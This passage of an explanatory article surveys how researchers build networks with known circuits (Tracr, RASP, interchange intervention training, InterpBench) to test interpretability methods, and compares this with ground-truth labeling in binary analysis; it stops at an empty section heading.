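# Building trustworthy ground truth for testing interpretability methods

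## Why do interpretability methods need networks with known answers?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers study the numbers inside the network as well as the outputs. Some of their methods search for the parts of a network that carry out a given task, and others look for the concepts it represents. To check whether a method gives correct results, a researcher needs a network whose correct explanation is already known. Nobody has that explanation for networks trained in the ordinary way, so researchers also build networks whose workings they choose in advance, and run the methods on those. A test's ground truth is the answer counted as correct when the test scores a method. A label is one item of ground truth, such as "this connection is part of the mechanism".

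Binary analysis, the recovery of a program's structure from its machine code, has the same need. Its tools must work on programs whose source code is missing, but developers must test them on programs with source code so they can check the results. The field has faced this problem for longer than interpretability has, and its researchers have measured how some of their benchmarks were misleading.

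### The parts of a transformer

Most current interpretability work is about transformers, the kind of network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Training fixes the model's weights, which then stay the same for every input. An activation is a number or list of numbers that the model computes while processing a particular input.

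Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the architecture in terms that are still standard. At each token's position the model keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of the token. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. Two kinds of component do this work:

- An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how much weight to give each earlier position (researchers say that it "attends" to a position) and copies information from there to the current one.
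- An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons.

Because the components only add to the stream, its content after layer ℓ is a sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it in essentially this form:

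$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here h₀ is the initial encoding, and Attnₖ and MLPₖ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer k added. This leaves out a rescaling step. The formula lets a researcher ask what each component contributed, although each contribution depends on what earlier components added.

A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for a concept, such as the colour blue or the presence of a personal name. Researchers often look for features as directions in the space of activations rather than as single neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Rare features can share with little interference because they seldom occur together. *Looking Inside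 Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk by Olah (2023), described small artificial networks in which five features fitted into two dimensions once the features were rare enough.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that together carry out a particular task.

### Removing an attention head

Evidence for a circuit usually comes from ablation. Researchers replace a component's activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and measure how the output changes.

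Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied this to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary". They measured how far the logit for the right name exceeded the logit for the wrong one, and the difference averaged 3.56. They found three heads in the later layers, which they called name movers, that attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with an average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This preserved the information that a name belongs in this place but removed the information about which name. Setting the output to zero had given noisier results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value.

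The three name movers normally copy the name to the output, but ablating all of them reduced the model's margin by only 5%. Other heads that don't normally do this copying took over. A small effect under ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing in the intact network.

To test faithfulness, researchers instead keep the circuit, ablate everything outside it, and check how closely the output matches the full model's. Wang and colleagues' final circuit has 26 heads and kept 87% of the margin, with the MLP layers left in place. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, so faithfulness is a matter of degree.

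### The analogy with reverse engineering

A programmer writes source code, which has readable names for its variables and functions. A compiler translates the source code into machine code, and the resulting file is called a binary. Developers often remove the names and other helpful records from a binary before they release it, which leaves a stripped binary. Disassembly translates the bytes back into readable machine instructions. This is hard because data can sit among the instructions, and because instructions on many processors differ in length, so starting one byte too late may produce a different sequence. Stripped binaries also do not usually mark function boundaries, the places where functions begin or end, so an analysis tool has to infer them.

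*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the name "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classification. A year later, Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition, comparing the task to that of a programmer turning complicated binaries into readable source code. The term has since broadened, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current uses, one of which covers all interpretability research in AI. Tests with known circuits assume the narrowest use, in which an explanation has to identify causes inside the network.

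*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's weights to a program's binary, its architecture to the processor, its activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable. Someone reverse engineering a stripped binary and someone studying a network can both inspect and run the whole system, but neither has names for its variables or features. The reverse engineer must decide which parts of memory form a variable before asking what it means, just as the researcher must divide activations into features before interpreting them. Both also face too many possible inputs to try them all, which is why studying the finite code or weights is worthwhile.

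A program's memory is usually easier to divide into meaningful parts than a neural network's activations. Olah notes that most bytes in a program's memory hold a single thing, while many neurons do not.

A larger difference is how the two are made. Software passes from a plan to source code to a binary, whereas training turns an objective directly into weights. In Olah's words, "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Olah does not draw the consequence for testing, but it can be inferred from this contrast. To test a tool that finds function boundaries, a researcher can take a program with public source code, compile it, keep the compiler's record of where each function starts, strip the binary, and compare the tool's output with the record. If the record looks wrong, the researcher can inspect the compiler. Neither check is possible for an ordinary trained network, because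 the training code specifies how the weights should change but not the algorithm they end up carrying out, and no step of training writes that algorithm down.

### Why a good fit is not proof

Without such a record, researchers compare an explanation with the network's own behaviour. This catches many errors, but explanations that pass can still be wrong.

Some explanations of networks are merely plausible. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined an attention head in a small model, Pythia-160M, that earlier researchers had called a "previous-token head". On 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. More thorough analyses have also needed revision. Barez and colleagues recount the study of networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining mathematical objects,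 such as performing one reordering of a list after another. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered another, and Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

An explanation can also be faithful but incomplete. Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits side by side, either of which is enough for the task. An explanation that lists only one of them is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of the mechanism. In their real model, a simpler circuit, without the backup heads and without certain heads that push against the right answer, was about as faithful as their full 26-head circuit. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the full circuit and the whole model differently. Removing some sets made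 the two margins differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, so even the full circuit was incomplete.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough to test every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits that reproduced the function without error. Each could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, all consistent with the activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested these matches with interchange interventions, which run the model on one input while setting chosen activations to their values on another. This test is stricter than matching outputs, and both algorithms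 passed it perfectly, with a total of 159 different assignments of steps to neurons.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. The networks were tiny, and the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, which suggests that spare capacity causes part of the ambiguity. But the ambiguity remained in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict or control a model. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour, but not for someone who claims that a method has recovered the algorithm the network uses.

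Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) state in *InterpBench* that a procedure for checking circuits is valid only if it separates true circuits from false ones, and that nobody knows the true circuits of the models researchers care about. If faithfulness is the only standard and wrong circuits can meet it, a method that searches for faithful circuits will get a perfect score for finding wrong ones.

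### Where known answers come from

Researchers at present take ground truth from four sources:

- Compiled programs: a researcher writes an algorithm as a short program, and a tool such as Tracr computes the weights of a transformer that carries it out, with no training involved.
- Circuits imposed in training: a researcher chooses a circuit and trains a network under penalties that push its internal computation to follow that circuit, as in the InterpBench collection.
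- Planted behaviours or features: a researcher trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, or generates artificial data from features chosen beforehand, and then checks whether a method finds them.
- Circuits found by people: a researcher takes a circuit that earlier analysts worked out in an existing model, such as the 26 heads in GPT-2 small, and scores a method by its agreement with them.

Circuits found by people are the only ones on this list that come from naturally trained models, meaning models trained only on their task or data with no structure imposed. Their correctness is also the hardest to establish, for the reasons given above. Publishing these circuits creates another problem when the method under test is a language model, because the model may have memorised the answers. Haklay and colleagues built an automated analyst on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations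 with published ones on six tasks. On at least one task, they found signs that the model had memorised the published answer.

### Labels, scores and transfer

A good result on a network with a known answer can mislead for three separate reasons, and each calls for its own check.

The label may be wrong, because training can route part of the computation through components the designer didn't intend the network to use. It is also unsettled whether every network has one correct answer. Barez and colleagues list as an open problem whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all.

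A test's score may not measure how well a method recovers the true components. If the test counts how many true components a method finds but doesn't penalize false alarms, a method that names every component in the network gets a perfect score without distinguishing the true ones from the rest. Under the same rule, a tool for binaries that marked every byte as the start of a function would also get a perfect score (this parallel is an inference from the arithmetic).

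The result may not hold for naturally trained networks, even when the labels are right and the score is sound. Gupta and colleagues raise this objection to compiled transformers, in which most weights and activations are zero and no features are in superposition. A method could do well on such a network because the network contains so little that could mislead it.

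## How are transformers with known circuits built?

Compiling a program into a transformer gives every component a known function, but the weights look very different from learned ones. Training a network to follow a chosen circuit gives more natural weights, but researchers then have to check that training produced the intended circuit. The chosen circuit usually comes from a compiled program, so the two methods are often used together.

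### A programming language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced the programming language RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) in 2021. Each of its operations corresponds roughly to something that part of a transformer can do. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) explains RASP with small examples.

A variable in RASP is a sequence operation, or s-op, which takes the input and returns one value for each position. The built-in s-op `tokens` returns the input itself, so `tokens("hello")` gives [h, e, l, l, o]. Another, `indices`, returns the position numbers, so `indices("hello")` gives [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. S-ops correspond to the contents of the residual stream.

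An elementwise operation computes a value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. For example, `3*indices` on "hello" gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12].

To move information between positions, a program uses `select` and `aggregate`, which together do the work of an attention head. The `select` instruction takes two s-ops and a condition, and checks the condition for every pair of positions. It returns a selector, a grid of 1s and 0s in which each row shows where one position reads from:

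$$\mathrm{select}(\mathrm{indices}, [1,0,2], <)(\text{"abc"}) = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The top row belongs to the position with the value 1. Only index 0 is below 1, so the row contains a single 1. The middle row is empty because no index is below 0, and the bottom row contains two 1s because indices 0 and 1 are both below 2. The `aggregate` instruction then averages another s-op over the selected positions. If that s-op holds [10, 20, 30], the top row gives 10, the empty row gives 0 and the bottom row gives 15, the average of 10 and 20. The result is [10, 0, 15].

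RASP covers only part of what attention heads in trained models can do, because its selectors can only include a position or leave it out, while a trained head can spread its attention in any proportions.

### From program to weights

Lindner and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wrote Tracr to compile RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer, minus layer normalization (a rescaling step that most transformers include). They first had to restrict the language in a few ways:

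- A program can't join two selectors with "and" or "or", because an attention head compares only one set of values with one other set.
- The programmer must mark each s-op as categorical, with a separate dimension for each possible value, or as numerical, with a single dimension that holds the number.
- Every input must start with a special beginning-of-sequence token. A RASP selector may select nothing, but a head's attention weights always add up to 1, so the head needs a default place to attend.

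With these restrictions they could still compile programs for every task in the original RASP paper, after rewriting a few of them. Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph, with a node for each operation and arrows showing which results each operation uses.
2. It lists the values that each node could produce. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite, though it may include some values that never occur.
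3. It translates each node separately into a piece of a transformer. Elementwise operations become MLPs, which act as lookup tables for categorical values and as piecewise linear approximations for numerical ones. Each select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head. The selector determines where the head attends, and the aggregate operation determines what it copies.
4. It assigns the pieces to layers so that every result is ready before another piece needs it. The method is a rule of thumb and sometimes uses more layers than necessary.
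5. It gives each s-op its own dimensions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves them throughout the network.
6. It writes out the weight matrices. Until this point the model exists in an intermediate language, Craft, in which every dimension has a name.

Lindner and colleagues compare Craft to assembly language, the readable form of machine code that a compiler can produce between source code and binary. Tracr also provides ground truth by recording which component came from which line of the program. An ordinary compiler can similarly record where each function starts, although Lindner and colleagues do not make this comparison.

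### A worked example

The program `frac_prevs` computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", counting the current one:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiled model has two attention layers, two MLP layers, and a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve of the dimensions encode the input: the token at each position, the position's number, and a constant 1 that other components can use. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Lindner and colleagues run the model on the beginning-of-sequence token followed by x, a, c, x.

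Attention layer 1 does nothing and is there only because the architecture always starts with attention. MLP 1 carries out the first line of the program by writing a 1 into the `is_x` dimension wherever the token is "x". Attention layer 2 carries out the other two lines with a single head that attends equally to every position up to the current one and averages their `is_x` values. MLP 2 does nothing, and the output step reads the answer from the `frac_prevs` dimension.

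| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `is_x`, from MLP 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Indices that attention layer 2 reads | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 |
| Attention weight on each | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| `frac_prevs`, from attention layer 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A real attention head never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, because it computes its weights by exponentiating a score for each position and dividing by the total. Tracr gets the weights of unselected positions very close to zero by making the scores far apart. A selected position scores 1, an unselected one 0 and the beginning-of-sequence token ½, and Tracr multiplies these scores by 100. Each selected position then outweighs the beginning-of-sequence token by a factor of about e⁵⁰, so the selected positions share nearly all the attention equally. If the program selects nothing, the beginning-of-sequence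 token has the highest score and receives nearly all the attention instead.

The circuit therefore includes MLP 1, the head in attention layer 2, and the connection from MLP 1 to that head. Attention layer 1 and MLP 2 are outside the circuit, so including either is an error.

### How compiled weights differ from learned ones

The objection to compiled transformers was that most of their weights and activations are zero and no features are in superposition. Both properties come from how Tracr lays out the residual stream. Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions, so no features are in superposition. Each component reads and writes only a few of those dimensions, so its weights for all the others are zero. Tracr also reserves a variable's dimensions in every layer, even if only one layer uses them. Gupta and colleagues note that a compiled model uses only a small portion of its activations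 for its task.

The layout also makes the models easy to read. Each variable lies along its own axis, so anyone looking at the activations of `frac_prevs` can see `is_x` switch on at each "x" without special tools. Lindner and colleagues point out that rotating the axes would hide this. They warn that an interpretability tool might rely on such conveniences, and recommend treating a test on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

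The models also differ in what they compute. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and its circuits often work by making some tokens a little more or less likely. RASP programs return definite answers and can't express this kind of computation.

### Compressing a compiled model

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by squeezing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. If the original stream has D dimensions and the new one has d, they train a single matrix W with D rows and d columns. Whenever a component writes to the stream, they multiply its output by W, and whenever a component reads from the stream, they multiply what it reads by the transpose Wᵀ. A component that used to read x therefore reads xWWᵀ, which has to be close to x in the respects that matter for the task. All other weights stay frozen. The training loss has two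 parts with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{Loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \big(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2$$

Here f(x) is the compiled model's output and hᵢ(x) is the output of its layer i. Hats mark the same quantities in the compressed model. The sum penalizes the compressed model for reaching the right answer through different intermediate results.

The `frac_prevs` model could be compressed from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of performance. With 8 dimensions, the variables that the task needs (whether the token is "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly kept their own dimensions. The compressed model dropped the dimensions for the tokens a, b and c, which don't affect the answer. The position numbers, only one of which is active at a time, shared dimensions, as in superposition.

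This kind of compression trains only W, so the model keeps the same heads and MLPs in the same order. Gupta and colleagues regard this as a shortcoming, because components that were entirely zero remain in the compressed model.

However, compression can change how the model stores its variables. Lindner and colleagues also compressed `sort_unique`, a program that finds each number's position in sorted order and moves it there. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled model's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The compiled model stores the target position as a categorical variable, with one dimension for each possible position, while the compressed model seems to store it as a single number.

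Lindner and colleagues conclude that the compiler's annotations are no longer exact ground truth after compression. A label such as "this MLP computes the target position" may still be right when one such as "the target position occupies these dimensions" is wrong. Compression is therefore a bigger problem for tests of feature-finding methods than for tests of circuit-finding ones, though this last point is an inference.

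### Training a network to follow a circuit

Another way to get realistic weights is to train a new network from scratch and control what its components compute. Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange intervention training (IIT) for this purpose in 2022. IIT needs a high-level model that specifies the intended algorithm, a low-level model (the network to train), and an alignment that assigns each variable of the high-level model to one or more components of the network. In InterpBench, the high-level model is usually a transformer compiled with Tracr.

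The training makes the same interchange intervention on both models and penalizes any difference between their outputs. Write IntInv(M, b, s, V) for the output of model M on a base input b when V has the value it would have on a source input s. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\Big(\text{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V^H),\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\Big)$$

where M^H is the high-level model, M^L is the network, V^H is a high-level variable and Π(V^H) is the set of components aligned with it.

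In the `frac_prevs` example, the base input could be x, a, c, x and the source input a, x, a, a. On the source, `is_x` is [0, 1, 0, 0]. Using these values in place of the high-level model's own when it runs on the base changes its output from [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2] to [0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4]. The network should give the same new output when it runs on the base with the aligned MLP's activation taken from the source. If it doesn't, either that MLP isn't computing `is_x` or the rest of the network isn't using the result as the program does.

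Gupta and colleagues identified a gap in IIT, which never intervenes on components that have no counterpart in the high-level model. In their example, the high-level model computes 3x + 2, and the network has three nodes, only one of which is supposed to be in the circuit. The network can be perfectly accurate, and its circuit node can pass every intervention, even though the other two nodes still affect the output.

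For example, suppose the network adds up its three nodes. The circuit node computes 3x + 2, and the two nodes outside the circuit compute x and −x. On the input 1, the sum is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. Replacing the circuit node's value with its value on the input 4 changes the sum to 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which matches the high-level model, so the network passes. But making the same replacement for the node that computes x changes the sum to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so this node can affect the output even though it is labeled as outside the circuit.

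Gupta and colleagues' remedy is strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which adds a loss for these outside components:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\Big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, V^L)\Big)$$

Here V^L is a component that the alignment leaves out, and y_b is the correct output for the base input. This loss trains the network to keep giving the right answer when such a component's activation is replaced with its activation on another input. In the invented example, the loss would penalize the 8, because the right answer is still 5. A third loss, which IIT also uses, trains the network to give correct outputs without any intervention.

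In the original procedure, each training step disturbs only one component outside the circuit. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Evan Anders (2024) suggested that two outside heads might therefore both do part of the task and compensate for each other, since at least one would always be intact. Anders included each outside component in the intervention with a probability of 50%, so that training often disturbs several at once. Anders also added the three losses together and updated the weights once per batch, whereas Gupta and colleagues had made three separate updates. Anders was only guessing that networks learned to compensate in this way, but Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the models they added later.

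Even with the strict loss, a component outside the circuit can still affect the output. It can contribute a constant amount, because swapping one input for another leaves a constant unchanged. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing some of these components' activations with zero changes the output. The training also doesn't constrain what these components do on inputs unlike those in the task.

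The labels are also coarse, because SIIT treats each attention head as one unit. A head computes separate queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and values, which determine what it copies. The labels show whether a head is in the circuit, but not which of these parts the circuit uses.

### The InterpBench collection

InterpBench is Gupta and colleagues' collection of networks trained with SIIT. The first version had 17 models and the current one has 86. By their count, 85 of these follow compiled RASP programs. They generated 26 of the programs by prompting GPT-4 and took 59 from another collection, TracrBench. The tasks include reversing a sequence, removing repeated tokens and checking whether each number is prime.

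The remaining model follows a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for sentences such as the one about Mary and John. The first step finds a name that occurs twice, the second passes that name on, and the third raises the scores of all the other names. Gupta and colleagues wrote this circuit by hand, without RASP, and assigned each step to a whole layer of the network.

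The networks are small. Tracr usually needs only one or two attention heads per layer. Gupta and colleagues used up to four, which leaves spare heads outside the circuit that a method might wrongly include. They aligned each compiled head with a random head in the same layer, and each MLP with that layer's MLP. They also halved the size of each head. The indirect-object model has six layers with four heads each and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. Most models took between one and eight hours to train on a single GPU.

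Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main program-based models until they scored 100% on two measures, using inputs held back from training:

- Interchange intervention accuracy is how often the network and the high-level model give the same output after the same intervention on aligned components.
- Strict interchange intervention accuracy is how often the network's output stays the same after an intervention on an outside component.

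The 69 program-based models added later come very close to this standard but don't all meet it. Their lowest scores are 99.90% on the ordinary measure and 99.62% on the strict one.

To test whether the strict loss was necessary, Gupta and colleagues trained a second set of networks with the same settings but without that loss. They replaced each component's activation with its activation from another input and counted how often the output changed. In the networks trained with plain IIT, several components outside the circuit had large effects. If a discovery method reported one of these, the test would count it as an error even though the network does use that component.

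The strictly trained networks did much better. In 12 of the 16 main tasks, no outside component had a measurable effect. The largest effect was in `frac_prevs`, where one outside component changed 9% of outputs. The test counted a numerical output as changed only if it moved by at least 0.05, so a network could reach 100% in training while outside components still had some influence. In 11 of the tasks, swapping any component inside the circuit changed every output. The effects were smaller in the others, and the circuit for one trivial task, returning the input unchanged, includes a component with no effect.

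So SIIT largely solves the problem that IIT leaves, at least for the kind of intervention used in training. Gupta and colleagues also report that the weights of SIIT models are distributed much more like those of naturally trained networks than Tracr's are.

### How varied are the circuits?

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) later examined the collection closely because they wanted to train a network on some of its circuits and test it on others. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, they count 84 models based on RASP programs and two versions of the indirect-object model. Gupta and colleagues report the same total but split it differently, possibly because they list one task, removing consecutive duplicate tokens, among both the main models and the later additions.

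Tan and colleagues found that one of the 84 released models was defective. Once they had merged each head's queries, keys and values, another 48 models each had the same circuit as one of 8 models they kept. The 83 working models therefore have at most 35 different circuits.

Judging from the list of tasks, much of this repetition probably comes from how Tracr compiles programs. Many of the programs apply a single function to each number, such as squaring it, cubing it or taking its sine. Tracr turns any such function into an MLP that works as a lookup table, so these programs differ in their tables but have the same connections between components. Eighty-four good scores are therefore weaker evidence about a circuit-finding method than they would be if all the circuits were different.

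Tan and colleagues also give the sizes of the 16 cases they set aside for testing, 15 of which come from InterpBench. With the parts of each head counted separately, the median network has 56 nodes and 262 possible connections, and the median circuit has 16 nodes and 18 connections. The largest network has 128 nodes and 1,520 connections, and the largest circuit has 66 connections.

Tan and colleagues tried to add more variety by applying SIIT to 30 more programs from TracrBench, but could keep only 8. One program didn't compile within the time limit, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. Gupta and colleagues had already found that training was unreliable for some tasks, with results that depended heavily on the random starting point and the weight of the strict loss. A collection that includes only the successes will tend to favour circuits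 that are easy to train.

Training can also take a long time. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a newly trained indirect-object model with the same number of layers, heads and dimensions as the one in InterpBench. The new model's final training run took 70 hours on an H100, a much more powerful processor than the one Gupta and colleagues used.

### Larger testbeds and newer compilers

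Writing the programs used to be a bottleneck. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 RASP programs and their compiled transformers, the largest of which has 2.7 million parameters. Most of the programs use 3 to 10 RASP functions, and the longest uses 43. Language models wrote some of the programs and people wrote the rest. Each program had to run without errors, give the right output on 1,000 examples, pass Tracr's validator and compile. The compiled transformer then had to give the right output on the same examples.

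In 2024 the best language model tested, GPT-4-turbo, wrote correct RASP for only 57 of 101 tasks, although it solved 96% of them in Python. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes leading models that read the rules of a game and write the weights of a small network that plays it, without using a compiler. In one of these networks only 815 of 20,486 weights are non-zero, and only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. The models' design notes describe what each unit should compute, so the notes could in principle serve as labels. Judging by how these networks are made, though, a language model, unlike Tracr, doesn't guarantee that the weights match the notes, so someone would have to test each network.

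Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend their compiled models for testing methods but not for developing them, because the weights are so unlike learned ones. They argue that a method that works on trained transformers should also work on compiled ones, so a failure on a compiled model counts against the method, even if a success proves little. Lindner and colleagues are less sure, because a method might rely on some property that trained models have and compiled ones lack. Such a method could fail on a compiled model and still work on trained ones.

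Newer compilers can handle more kinds of program. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a language and compiler that support loops. All layers of an ALTA model share the same weights, so each layer repeats the same step. One ALTA program checks whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. At each layer, one more position combines its own value with the finished result from the position to its left. On the input 1, 0, 1, the positions hold 1, 1, 0 after two layers, and the final 0 means the number of 1s is even.

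ALTA also avoids some very large lookup tables. To check whether a five-letter string is on a list of words, a simple table needs an entry for every possible string, which is 26⁵ or about 11.9 million. ALTA instead stores a set of rules, with one hidden unit for each, so the size depends on how many rules the program has. Like Tracr, ALTA is limited by its lack of layer normalization and its all-or-nothing attention. It also offers little support for numerical computation and none for probabilistic outputs. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of compilers and language models, identifies the scale of the programs and the variety of operations as the main limits of this line of work.

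Other researchers have trained a network first and recovered its program afterwards. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2023 method by Friedman and colleagues, who restricted training to weights that correspond to a valid RASP program, so that software can convert the trained network into readable code. The network's algorithm is therefore known, even though nobody chose it in advance. However, the restriction also keeps the categorical variables and all-or-nothing attention that make compiled models unlike ordinary ones.

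### Several circuits in one network

Almost every network described so far performs a single task, whereas a language model performs many with the same components. Anders used SIIT to train networks in which several known circuits share MLPs but not attention heads. The circuits were based on four simple tasks, two of them about parentheses. Anders first trained each circuit into its own network to check that a transformer could learn it, then trained several into one network.

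Anders wanted to produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, to create a realistic test for sparse autoencoders (networks meant to separate such mixtures into single concepts). Anders didn't force the circuits to share neurons, hoping that training would lead to it naturally. The circuits do overlap at the level of whole MLPs, but Anders ran out of time to check whether they share neurons, so it is unknown whether the neurons are polysemantic.

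A more ambitious approach puts a known algorithm into a model that already does other things. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) does this by training a pretrained language model to reproduce, layer by layer, the internal representations of a transformer compiled with Tracr. Qwenputer, a compiler that Divyansh Agrawal released in 2026, builds a computer into the weights of a pretrained language model. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) extends Qwenputer to compile one language model into another.

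Compiled transformers have been criticized for containing too little that could mislead an interpretability method. Putting a known circuit into a pretrained model could address this, because the circuit would sit among millions of learned weights. But the pretrained model may already have its own way of doing the task, which nobody has labeled, so the builder might know only part of the ground truth.

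## How do binary-analysis researchers decide what the right answer is?

An optimizing compiler merges, splits and rewrites functions to make a program faster, so the binary may no longer match the source. Working out what a disassembler should find in the binary can therefore be hard, even for someone who has the source code and can inspect every stage of the compilation. Researchers have to decide whether their ground-truth labels should describe the source or the binary, and then find a way of collecting them that doesn't add errors of its own.

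Alves-Foss and Venugopal (2022), in *The Inconvenient Truths of Ground Truth for Binary Analysis*, examined more than 50 binary-analysis papers and found that many didn't discuss how they had obtained their ground truth.

### When the binary doesn't match the source

Alves-Foss and Venugopal take two examples from the GNU assembler, which they compiled with Intel's compiler. Its source code contains a function called `fix_syms`. In the binary, the function begins like this:

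| Address | Name | What the instruction does |
|---|---|---|
| 80b41c0 | `fix_syms` | Copies the first argument from the stack to a register |
| 80b41c4 | | Copies the second argument from the stack to a register |
| 80b41c8 | `fix_syms.` | Begins the function's own work |

The compiler has given the function two entry points. Code from other files passes its arguments on the stack, an area of memory, and calls 80b41c0. Code from the same file passes them in registers, which is faster, and calls 80b41c8. No jump or return separates the code at the first address from the code at the second, so execution continues from one into the other.

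A tool could reasonably report either one function here or two. The source code has one, so a researcher who labels from the source would count a reported function at 80b41c8 as a false alarm. But calls in the binary can go to two addresses, and the symbol table (a list of names and addresses that the compiler stores in the file) has an entry for each.

The other example is `integer_constant`, which converts a string of digits into a number. Its first parameter is the radix, the base of the digits. Every call in this program passes a constant radix, so the compiler produced separate versions for bases 10, 16, 2 and 8, plus an unused fifth version for any other base. In each specialized version, it simplified the line `number = number * radix + digit`. Instead of multiplying, the base 16 version shifts the number left by four bits, and the base 2 version adds the number to itself.

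The source code has one function with a radix parameter, but the binary contains five functions. Four of them don't use the radix, although callers still put it on the stack.

Alves-Foss and Venugopal recommend labeling the binary as compiled. Under this rule, a tool should report five functions for `integer_constant`, and the radix isn't a parameter of the four that don't use it. If the compiler has inlined a function, meaning it copied the function's body into its caller, the function no longer exists and a tool shouldn't report it. A tool should report functions that the compiler adds. Matching a binary to its source requires different labels, which record which part of the source each part of the binary came from.

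The rule doesn't settle every case. Alves-Foss and Venugopal define a function as a unit with an entry point and one or more exits, where an exit can be a return, a jump to the start of another function, or a call that never returns. By this definition, `fix_syms` looks like two functions because it has two entry points, but the first part has none of these exits. They leave the question open, noting only that the symbol table lists two functions.

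The end of a function can be as unclear as its start. Compilers often insert padding bytes between functions. Intel's compiler counts these as part of the preceding function, but GCC, the GNU compiler, doesn't. The scoring script for ByteWeight, a program that learns to find function boundaries, counted any reported length that was too short as correct. Alves-Foss and Venugopal assume this was a workaround for the padding, but ByteWeight's paper and documentation didn't mention the rule. The same rule would also accept results from a tool that stopped halfway through every function.

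Anyone labeling a neural network faces the same choice between source and object, though this parallel is an inference. The compressed `sort_unique` transformer seems to store the target position differently from its program, so a correct description of the network would be scored as an error against labels taken from the program.

### Labels from people and from other disassemblers

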